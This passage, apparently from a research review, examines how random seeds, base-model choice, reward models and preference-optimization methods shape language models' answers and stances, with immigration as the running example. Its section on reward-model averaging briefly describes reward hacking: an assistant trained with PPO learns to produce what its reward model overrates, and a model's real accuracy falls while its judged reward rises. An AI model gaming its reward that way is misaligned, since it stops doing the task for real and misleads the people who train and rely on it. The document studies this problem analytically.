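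McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to what D'Amour and colleagues later called underspecification, and suggest that more varied training sentences might reduce it.

### Equal scores, different answers

Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, separate the effect of a seed on a model's total score from its effect on individual answers. They give the example of two models that both score 60% but agree on only 20% of the questions. With ten yes-or-no questions, this could happen as follows:

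| | Questions 1–4 | Questions 5–6 | Questions 7–10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with seed 42 | Right | Right | Wrong | 60% |
| Model with seed 52 | Wrong | Right | Right | 60% |

Both models scored 60%, but changing the seed reversed eight of the ten answers, the most possible at that score. Two models with the same score would agree on every question if they made the same four mistakes, and on about 52% of questions if their mistakes were unrelated.

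The team fine-tuned two real models with ten seeds on each of a dozen language tasks and compared all 45 pairs of seeds. These are some of the results for Llama 3.2 3B, which they fine-tuned with LoRA:

| Task | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | Average agreement between two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 96.8% | 0.3 points | 98.3% |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 68.7% | 1.6 points | 85.9% |
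| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 72.5% | 1.6 points | 81.1% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 68.7% | 2.8 points | 71.7% |

The average scores on WiC and RTE were the same, but a new seed changed about 14% of the answers on WiC and 28% on RTE. A model with steadier scores could also give less consistent answers. On BoolQ, the standard deviation of scores was 7.4 points for RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller model, and only 1.6 for Llama, yet two copies of Llama agreed on 81% of answers, compared with 87% for two copies of RoBERTa. Agreement tended to be higher on tasks with more training examples, but the correlation was only 0.43.

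Some of this disagreement could come from the base model rather than from fine-tuning. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) measured both sources of disagreement for five sizes of BERT. They pretrained each size with ten seeds and fine-tuned every resulting model five times. At the largest size, two models from the same pretraining run disagreed on 8.6% of the cases in a sentence-comparison task, and two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on 10.1%. At the smallest size, the figures were 7.2% and 10.7%.

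The fine-tuning seed alone produced most of the disagreement, especially in larger models. But these models were fine-tuned for one narrow task, with thousands of right answers. An assistant's fine-tuning data may contain very little about immigration, so the base model would determine more of its answer on that topic.

### Seeds and cognitive biases

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied whether cognitive biases in language models come from pretraining, the fine-tuning data or chance. They measured 32 of these biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment and resemble stances more than test scores do. In the framing effect, for example, people prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two are equivalent.

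They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute and T5-11B from Google, using LoRA and three seeds for each. They trained OLMo on Tulu-2, a curated collection of conversations, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The models' developers had used the same datasets, although the team cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

To measure a bias, they asked each question in two versions, one of which contained something that might trigger the bias. In a test of anchoring, the model plays a manager who must decide what share of the testing equipment to give to a new procedure. The neutral version simply asks for the share. The other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. For most of the biases, the score is

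score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ is the answer to the neutral version and a₂ the answer to the other one. The number k is 1 or −1, and it makes the score positive when the model shifts in the direction typical of people. If the model answers 50% to the neutral version and 70% after the mention of 74%, the score is 20/70, or about 0.29. A score near 0 means no systematic shift, and a negative score means a shift in the opposite direction. Thirty of the biases had 1,000 test cases each. For the other two, the certainty effect and belief bias, the score is the difference in how often the model picks a particular answer in the two versions.

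Some biases barely changed with the seed and others reversed. These are scores for OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2:

| Bias | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Endowment effect (overvaluing what one owns) | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| Framing effect | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Negativity bias (giving bad news more weight) | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
| Status quo bias (preferring things as they are) | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
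| MMLU accuracy | 45% | 46% | 45% |

All three models did equally well on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, but the third favored the status quo while the other two favored change. Across all 32 biases, the standard deviation between seeds averaged 0.10, about as large as the average bias, which was 0.11 ignoring sign. Three biases changed direction between seeds, scoring 0.10 or more with one seed and −0.10 or less with another.

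Itzhak and colleagues call this variability moderate, because scores on separate MMLU subjects varied nearly as much. They also argue that averaging over seeds reveals a stable pattern. For each bias, they compared the average score of their three models with the score of the developers' own fine-tuned model. The correlation was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so the averages accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in the developers' models. For example, the developers' version of T5 had a status quo bias of 0.86, while the team's three versions scored −0.01, 0.05 and 0.52. The seed may not explain all of that gap, since the team also used LoRA and less data than the developers did.

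### Training each base model on the other's data

The team then swapped the datasets, a design they call cross-tuning. They trained OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. If the fine-tuning data determined the biases, models trained on the same data should resemble each other. If the base model did, OLMo models should resemble each other whatever their fine-tuning data.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it is logical. The scores for logically valid arguments followed the base model:

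| Base model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on Tulu-2 (three seeds) | Trained on Flan (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.04 | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 |
| T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |

Neither OLMo nor T5 had a clear belief bias before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on either dataset moved OLMo in one direction and T5 in the other, with every seed. A base model can therefore have a tendency that only appears after fine-tuning, and testing the base model alone may miss it. However, the team chose to study belief bias knowing that the developers' versions of OLMo and T5 differed on it, which made this result more likely.

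To compare the models on all the biases, the team treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the distances between points. They grouped the models by base model, by fine-tuning data and at random, and calculated how well each grouping separated them. One of their measures, the silhouette score, is the average over all models of

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a model's average distance to the others in its own group and b is its average distance to the other group. A score of 1 would mean tight, distant groups, and a score near 0 means that the grouping says little about which models are alike.

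| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.104 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.24 | 1.28 | 0.028 |
| Chance | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.014 |

Grouping by base model separated the models better than at least 95% of random groupings, but grouping by fine-tuning data did not. When the team compared answers to individual scenarios instead of average scores, both groupings beat chance, and the base model still mattered more. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without information about their history almost reproduced the split between OLMo and T5. The result also held for six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B without LoRA.

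The base model therefore mattered more than the choice between these two datasets, but neither explained much. Fine-tuned models with different base models were only about 12% further apart than those with the same one. The experiment also cannot show whether the base model's influence came from its pretraining data, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and design too. The influence could also have come from the random seed used in pretraining, since each base model came from a single pretraining run.

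Three seeds are too few to estimate how much any one bias varies from seed to seed. LoRA may also keep a model closer to its base than full fine-tuning would. The experiment covers only supervised fine-tuning, not the reward models and preference optimization that often follow.

The biggest limit for questions like immigration is that these scores measure cognitive biases rather than opinions. Most of them measure how far an irrelevant detail moves the answer, which is closer to the instability that paraphrase tests detect than to a stance. A base model could determine how easily the wording sways an assistant without determining which side it takes. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions, and one full of arguments about immigration might have had much more influence. Repeating opinion training with new seeds, as Liu and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

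### Why some behaviors change with the seed and others do not

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026) shows how differently a seed can affect several behaviors of one large model. The project fine-tuned a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with about 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. After spending weeks comparing datasets and training recipes, the researchers trained one configuration with three seeds:

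| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the letters in its reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Length of its reasoning, in words | 132 | 148 | 152 |

The average score varied by 7.7 points across seeds, more than any difference the researchers had found between single runs with different data or recipes. But every seed produced a model that reasoned in Greek, probably because the training examples consistently showed Greek reasoning. The original model had not reasoned in Greek on any of 1,000 Greek questions.

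In the logic test, the model is given some facts and must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one case, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements it labeled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model switched to answering "unknown". The researchers think the seed changed the model's default answer, not how well it reasons. A similar change could make an assistant that takes a side on immigration stay neutral instead, although nobody has tested this with the Greek models.

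Three runs give only a rough idea of the variation. The standard deviation of the average score was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The steady length of the reasoning is better evidence of stability than the share of Greek letters, which had reached its maximum and so was limited in how much it could vary.

The researchers calculate that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. When they pooled 15 runs, they did find one clear effect of the data. Six models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, while nine also trained on ordinary instructions and answers averaged 66.7. The two groups also used different versions of the dataset, which may explain part of the gap, but the comparison shows that a choice of data can have a large average effect that any single pair of runs might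 hide.

Fine-tuning can also push every copy in the same direction by different amounts. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times per setting and found that harmful answers became much more common every time. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness scores of a Llama model with 1 billion weights ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, though random sampling of the answers may account for some of that range. The seed also changed the strength of gender stereotypes in BERT, but not their direction.

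### Models that make decisions about people

Changing the seed can change the answer a particular person gets, even when the model's average score stays the same. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) studied models that decide whether a post is toxic. They fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa 40 times, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 models that performed about as well as a popular public one. For about 30% of the posts, the 35 models did not all give the same answer.

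Like the ambiguity measure of Marx and colleagues, this figure counts a post even if only one model answers differently from the rest. In that case, only about 6% of the possible pairs of models disagree about the post. The figure also tends to rise as researchers train more models, because each added model might give a different answer.

The decision depended on the seed for 38% of statements about race, but for only 20% of statements attacking women or men. The retrained models also disagreed about some posts on which all the human raters agreed, so their disagreement does not prove that people find the question hard.

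*Your fairness may vary* (2021) found a similar problem in another toxicity classifier. Its accuracy, averaged over toxic and harmless texts, stayed between 79% and 80% across seeds, but a measure of unfairness related to religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A developer who chose a seed by accuracy alone could have picked one of the fairest versions or one of the least fair.

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, use "fine-tuning multiplicity" to mean predictive multiplicity among models fine-tuned from the same base model. They turned rows of data into sentences and fine-tuned language models to predict outcomes such as whether someone is a good credit risk or has diabetes. For each setting, they trained 40 models with different seeds. Depending on the dataset and the number of training examples, the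 40 models gave conflicting predictions for 6% to 29% of cases, and the average pair of models disagreed on 2% to 11%.

Increasing the number of training examples from 64 to 512 cut the share of conflicting predictions from 29% to 16% on the diabetes data but raised it from 6% to 18% on the heart disease data. Even 512 is a small number for fine-tuning, so the pattern may differ with larger datasets.

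### Estimating disagreement without retraining

Training 40 models to find out which answers depend on the seed is expensive, and a single model's confidence can be misleading. Hamman and colleagues found that models gave conflicting predictions even for some cases in which they were very confident. They propose a measure called local stability, which needs only one model. It makes small random changes to the numbers that represent the input inside the model and checks how far the prediction moves:

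S(x) = (1/k) × Σᵢ f(xᵢ) − (1/k) × Σᵢ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|

Here f(x) is the probability the model gives to its answer for the original case, and x₁ to xₖ are altered versions of that case. The first term is the model's average confidence in that answer across the altered versions, and the second is the average change in its confidence.

Suppose a model is 90% confident that each of two applicants will repay a loan. For the first applicant, its confidence stays at 90% in three altered versions of the input, so the stability is 0.9. For the second, it is 90%, 50% and 40%. The average confidence is 0.6 and the average change from the original 90% is 0.3. Subtracting the change from the average gives a stability of only 0.3, even though the model was equally confident in both original predictions.

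The team compared the stability measure with the disagreement between retrained models. On a dataset about income, its rank correlation with the rate of disagreement was 0.96, compared with 0.62 for the model's confidence. But on German credit data, it did slightly worse than confidence, at 0.54 compared with 0.57. It was also much faster than retraining, since training one model and measuring its stability took about 24 minutes, while training 100 models on the income data took 456.

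On a larger dataset of hospital patients, 20% of the predictions were confident but unstable. The team did not check whether retrained models disagreed on those cases, because training 40 models would have taken more than five days.

Hamman and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the average prediction of the fine-tuned models is at least S(x) − ε with a probability of at least

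1 − exp(−kε²/32)

In practice, this guarantee is weak. The experiments used 30 altered versions of each case. With that many versions and ε set to 0.3, the formula guarantees a probability of only about 8%, and raising it to 95% would take more than 1,000 versions. The bound also holds only when ε exceeds a quantity that nobody can compute directly. The correlations are therefore better evidence for the measure than the proof is.

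The method requires access to the model's internal representation of the input, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model. It also needs a fixed set of answers. A researcher could apply it to immigration by asking an open model a yes-or-no question and measuring the probability of "yes", but they would have to retrain the model several times to find out whether the results predict anything about stances. There is some reason to expect they would, since Kabir and colleagues found that the stances most easily changed through training were also those that reversed under argument.

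A system can also take a vote among several models and decline to answer when they disagree too much. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that this reduces conflicting predictions and improves accuracy in medicine, where one model might recommend monitoring a patient and an equally good one might recommend intensive care. An assistant built this way would take a side on immigration only when copies fine-tuned with different seeds agreed. This would filter out stances that depend on the fine-tuning seed but keep any slant that all the copies inherited from their base model or shared training data.

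## How reward models acquire preferences that their training data did not settle

PPO trains the assistant to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model happens to give higher scores to one side of the immigration debate, training pushes the assistant toward that side, even if no rater expressed a view on immigration.

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with a part that outputs a single number, the score. They then train it on comparisons, in each of which a rater saw two answers to the same prompt and chose the better one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the scores of answers A and B into a prediction of the rater's choice:

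probability that the rater prefers A = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50%. If A is ahead by one point it is 73%, and by two points 88%. For each comparison, training tries to reduce the loss

log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so training raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

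A reward model's training loss includes only the pairs of answers that raters compared. Suppose the data contains thousands of comparisons about recipes and computer code but none between a supportive and an opposing answer on immigration. A model that scores the supportive answer one point higher then fits the data as well as one that scores it one point lower. Both models still score every answer they receive, using whatever the network learned from other text. If raters had compared supportive and opposing answers and split evenly, training would have pushed the model to score them equally, because equal scores would give the lowest loss.

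RewardBench 2 includes a test for arbitrary preferences. One prompt asks for a color of the rainbow and has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer, and the differences among the seven should be smaller than the gap between right and wrong. The leading models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100. The score combines both requirements, so it does not show how often a model strongly preferred one correct answer to another.

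### Twenty-five reward models that differ only by chance

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much a reward model's preferences depend on its random seeds. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. The pretraining seed determined the starting weights and which part of the corpus the model read, because no run was long enough to cover all of it. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size.

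The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, their mean accuracy in predicting which of two summaries a rater preferred was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. For replies from a helpful assistant, the figures were 69.2% and 0.6 points.

The team then had each reward model choose the best of several new answers written by a language model. This is how often two of the largest reward models chose the same summary:

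| Summaries to choose from | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 74% | 25% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |

When choosing among 16 candidates, reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant replies and at every model size. They still agreed far more often than chance, so they learned a good deal in common from the comparisons. Some of the disagreements may be trivial, since the two best summaries out of 16 can be nearly identical in quality and content. The disagreement rates therefore don't measure how often a new seed would reverse a preference between two opposing stances.

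The fine-tuning seed mattered too. Given 16 summaries to choose from, two of the largest models with the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning seeds chose different ones 43% of the time. For the smallest models, the figure was 30%.

Each reward model also overrated its own choices. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.2 points above an average summary. Models from the same pretraining run scored the same pick 2.0 points above average, and models from other pretraining runs scored it 1.7 points above. An answer therefore wins partly because of errors specific to the model that chose it.

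Training an assistant with PPO makes this worse, because the assistant learns to produce whatever its reward model overrates. As Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarizer this way, its summaries became less like the ones that raters had compared, and the reward models agreed less and less on how to rank them. Agreement fell most when the penalty for departing from the original model was weak. It was also lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds than between those that shared one.

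### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

If reward models make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that more of the apparent improvement from training is real when the reward model is closer to the true reward, and uses this result to show why averaging helps.

The benefit depends on how far the errors are independent. Suppose that m reward models each have errors with variance σ², and that any two of them have errors with correlation η. The variance of their average is

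σ² × (1 + η(m − 1)) / m

If the models' errors are uncorrelated (η = 0), the variance of their average score shrinks toward zero as the number of models, m, grows. If the errors are positively correlated, the variance cannot fall below ησ², where σ² is the variance of a single model's error, however many models the developer adds. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same limit in terms of accuracy. In its example, σ is 1 and a single scorer is right 84% of the time. Five independent scorers would be right 99% of the time, but five with a correlation of 0.5 would be right only 90% of the time, and adding more could not raise that above 92%.

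Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries, then had a still larger reward model compare the chosen summary with one from the original summarizer. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an average of five that shared a pretraining run, and 90.0% with an average of five from pretraining runs with different seeds. Reward models from different pretraining runs make less similar errors, so averaging them removes more of those errors. It is also much more expensive, because the developer has to pretrain five models.

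Averaging did not remove errors that the reward models shared. In the comparisons of assistant replies, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, so raters had shown no preference for lists. After PPO with any of three of the five individual reward models, or with the average of all five, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Training a summarizer for factual accuracy made its summaries shorter and left fewer numbers in them, both with every individual reward model and with the average.

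Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree usefully about borderline answers but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on answers very different from the training examples. Combining models from different developers may not solve this problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the average judgment of four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, as the reward. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the average reward kept rising. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that adding judges with correlated errors increases the number of votes more than the amount of information.

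### Using disagreement as a warning

A developer can also measure how much the reward models disagree and make the assistant more cautious where they do. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) did this in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, using ten reward models trained with the same settings on the same 50,000 or so comparisons.

The ten models gave very different scores to the same answer, even a factual one about who created Superman. Across four sets of test prompts, the variance of the ten scores ranged from 3 to 14, and the median was above 3.81 in every set. A variance of 3.81 is a standard deviation of about two points, and a two-point gap between two answers corresponds to an 88% preference for the higher-scoring one.

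Some of this variation is harmless. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the gaps between the scores unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine the general level of the scores. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also measured the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, and found that it varied substantially too. But one model could have gaps twice as large as another's and still rank every pair the same way. They did not count how often two models ranked a pair in opposite orders, which would be the closest equivalent to taking opposite sides.

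The ten were also less separate than the description suggests. To save computing time, the team trained one full reward model based on Google's Gemma 2B, froze nearly all of it, and trained ten small output layers on top, each with 2,048 weights. The study therefore could not measure differences that arise deeper in the network. It may also exaggerate the differences between the output layers, since some of the spread may be left over from their random starting weights. With everything else frozen, fitting each layer is a simple problem, and long training should bring all ten to similar answers, but the team trained them for only half a pass through the data.

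The proposed remedy penalizes the assistant more for moving away from its original behavior on answers that the reward models score very differently. The team trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, 80 times with ordinary PPO and 80 times with this penalty, and scored the results with a separate, larger reward model. Ordinary PPO left the model worse than it started in 29% of runs, compared with 5% with the penalty, and the average scores were about the same. On immigration, the penalty would keep an assistant close to its base model's split whenever the reward models disagreed. This would help keep the assistant from picking up a chance preference from the reward model, but it wouldn't remove one that the base model already had.

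### A political lean from data without politics

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that reward models shared a political preference even though their training comparisons contained no politics. They trained the reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets of scientific, encyclopedic and everyday facts. Less than about 2% of each dataset touched on politics, and they removed the political content they found. They built the reward models on Pythia models of three sizes and trained each of the 12 combinations of size and dataset on five different splits of the data.

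They then scored 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. The models favored left-leaning statements on immigration, climate and labor unions, but right-leaning ones on taxes.

Fulay and colleagues tested whether style could explain the lean, for example if words like "not" were more common in both false and right-leaning statements. A simple model that saw only short sequences of words reproduced the lean on one dataset but not on the other three. The cause is still unknown, and could be the base model, a real overlap between the factual data and political positions, or the way GPT-3.5 wrote the statements. Chance in the choice of training examples is unlikely to explain the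 lean, since it appeared across so many combinations. But the team used only one pretrained model of each size, so they could not test the effect of the pretraining seed.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

In a series of experiments at Oxford, researchers traced one shared preference back to the base model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading public reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

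One developer trained a Gemma reward model and a Llama reward model on the same comparisons. The Gemma model gave its highest score to "LOVE", followed by words such as "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The Llama model gave its highest score to "freedom" and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Raters probably never compared code fragments as answers, so each model had to extrapolate.

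This first study was weak evidence about base models in general. Reward models with the same base produced more similar rankings, but so did reward models with similar positions on a public leaderboard. When the team analyzed the two factors together, leaderboard position predicted the similarity of rankings far better than a shared base did.

In 2026, Christian and colleagues tested the difference more systematically, using 54 versions of the question and two lists of words that psychologists had compiled. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. One list contained words for agency, or individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom". The other contained words for communion, or relationships, such as "love" and "family". For the "best" versions, the six Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion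 words higher. For the "worst" versions, both differences reversed, as expected if the models were responding to meaning rather than ranking certain words highly regardless of the question.

The two groups' averages were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If the rankings followed bell curves, a random draw from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The gap was clearer at the top of the rankings, which matters most for training an assistant. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

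A second word list, covering moral values, gave less consistent results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama models favored words about authority and fairness, while Gemma models favored words about care, loyalty and sanctity. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse when the question was about the worst thing, so they may reflect a preference for the words themselves.

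### Tracing the preference to pretraining

If the reward models inherited this difference, the language models they were built from should show it too. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to agency and communion words as answers to the same questions. They found the same pattern in the assistants that developers use to build reward models and in the base models behind those assistants, so the difference existed before any post-training.

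They also compared the two assistants over the whole vocabulary. Reading the formula for fine-tuning with rewards backwards, one can treat Llama as a version of Gemma that someone has fine-tuned, and ask which reward would have produced it. That reward is proportional to log(q/p), where p is Gemma's probability for an answer and q is Llama's. The raw ratio gives absurd results for tokens that neither model would ever say, because one chance in a billion is still a thousand times one in a trillion. The team therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

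score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

If Gemma produces a word 1% of the time and Llama produces it 50% of the time, the score is about 1. The score for the one-in-a-billion token is almost zero.

The highest-scoring token was "Freedom", and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. The team repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap tended to grow with the size of the models.

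### How much preference data removes the difference

A reward model starts with its base model's leanings, but training on enough comparisons might remove them. To test this, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using identical data and settings.

The gap between the Gemma and Llama models was widest at the start of training on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and then narrowed. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama model came to favor "marriages" and "families" more. But the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and the rest of it did not close the gap.

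The team trained further pairs of models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference. The gap shrank as the number of comparisons grew, but it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of it.

That figure may not apply to other models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favored communion words even more strongly than the Gemma one, and the gap between it and the other two remained after training on the largest set. The team also found a large gap between a Llama and a Gemma reward model that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Those researchers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

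Christian and colleagues found that a value preference can survive preference training. They tested one-word answers rather than policy questions, so their results do not establish which political positions would follow from that preference. A model that ranks "freedom" above "love", for example, could use freedom to argue for open borders or for a nation's right to close them.

### Separating chance from inheritance

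Eisenstein and colleagues kept the design and the source of the text the same and changed only the random seeds, so the disagreement among their reward models comes from chance. Llama and Gemma differ in their training text, design, vocabulary and post-training, and any of these could have produced the gap between "Freedom" and "Love". Christian and colleagues showed that reward models inherit this gap, but did not show why the base models had it.

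The pretraining seed is unlikely to explain the gap, because every Llama model differed from every Gemma model in the same direction. If the seed decided the direction, some pairs should have differed the other way. This argument is weaker if the models in a family are not independent, and developers do sometimes train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Christian and colleagues also used fixed seeds for their own reward models, so they could not measure how much the gap varies between training runs.

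The choice of base model can still be arbitrary with respect to values, because developers have other reasons for choosing one. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that changing only the base model greatly affected a reward model's performance. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B were especially good at judging mathematics, better than some reward models ten times their size. A developer who chose Qwen for this reason might also get its preference for communion over agency without having considered either value.

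No study has measured both effects on the same scale, so it is unclear whether a new seed or a new base model changes a reward model's values more. Eisenstein and colleagues have released all 15 of their pretrained models. Researchers could train a reward model from each using identical comparisons, apply the one-word test, and check whether the spread between seeds is nearly as large as the gap between Llama and Gemma.

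### From the reward model to the assistant

The assistant and its reward model often start from the same model, for a practical reason. When Malik and colleagues trained an assistant with 17 different reward models, the assistant performed much worse if the reward model had started from a different model than it had. In that case, even a reward model with an excellent benchmark score often helped little.

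When the assistant and the reward model are built on the same base model, that model's leaning can influence the assistant twice. Suppose a reward model built on the earlier base model, which splits 60 to 40 in favor of immigration, inherits a preference of half a point for support. With β equal to 1, fine-tuning raises the supportive share to 71%, whereas a reward model from another family with the opposite preference would lower it to 48%, as in the earlier example. The penalty for moving away from the base model does not protect against the inherited preference, because it keeps the assistant close to the model that the preference came from.

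One reward model can also shape several assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports using a single reward model with 6 billion weights to train the PPO models of every size. If that reward model had acquired a preference by chance, it would have pushed all those assistants in the same direction, and anyone comparing them could have mistaken their agreement for evidence that the data had settled the question.

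## How the choice of fine-tuning data and method changes a model's positions

Bhatia and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning on WildChat or Alpaca moves a model's stances. They drew 550 test questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as abortion, the death penalty and immigration. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

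Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. The share was close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Fine-tuning on Alpaca changed the neutral share by 1 point and raised the supportive share by 15. Similar patterns appeared on other topics and in Qwen models.

To find the cause, the team searched both datasets for text close in meaning to the test questions and classified the stance of each match. They found that 72.3% of the WildChat matches were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca matches were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% avoided the question and 38% gave a balanced account. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, which often refused to take sides, so a model trained on those conversations learns to do the same.

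The two datasets differ in more than stance. WildChat, for instance, supplied over five times as many training examples, which may explain why it changed the models more. Bhatia and colleagues do not report repeating the training with new random seeds, but chance is unlikely to have produced the same contrast in two model families.

### When preference optimization changes a stance

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO resembles DPO but does not compare the model with its starting point, and its training signal weakens once the preferred answer is ahead of the rejected one by a set margin. With two popular preference datasets of about 61,000 comparisons each, the stances mostly stayed near where supervised fine-tuning had left them, although SimPO raised support for immigration by 18 points and for climate action by 27.

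The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take similar stances and differ in length, tone or style. Supportive and opposing answers to the immigration question therefore earn about the same reward, and training barely changes how often the model gives each.

To create a difference, the team had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the data the supportive answer was always the preferred one, and in the other the opposing answer was. These are the changes in the preferred stance's share, in percentage points, for the Llama model that had trained on WildChat:

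| Method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | +8 | −1 | +1 |
| DPO | +53 | +46 | +84 | +90 |
| SimPO | +15 | +2 | +43 | 0 |

The model's stance on abortion changed almost completely or hardly at all depending on the fine-tuning method, even with the same comparisons. A developer might choose DPO simply to avoid training a reward model.

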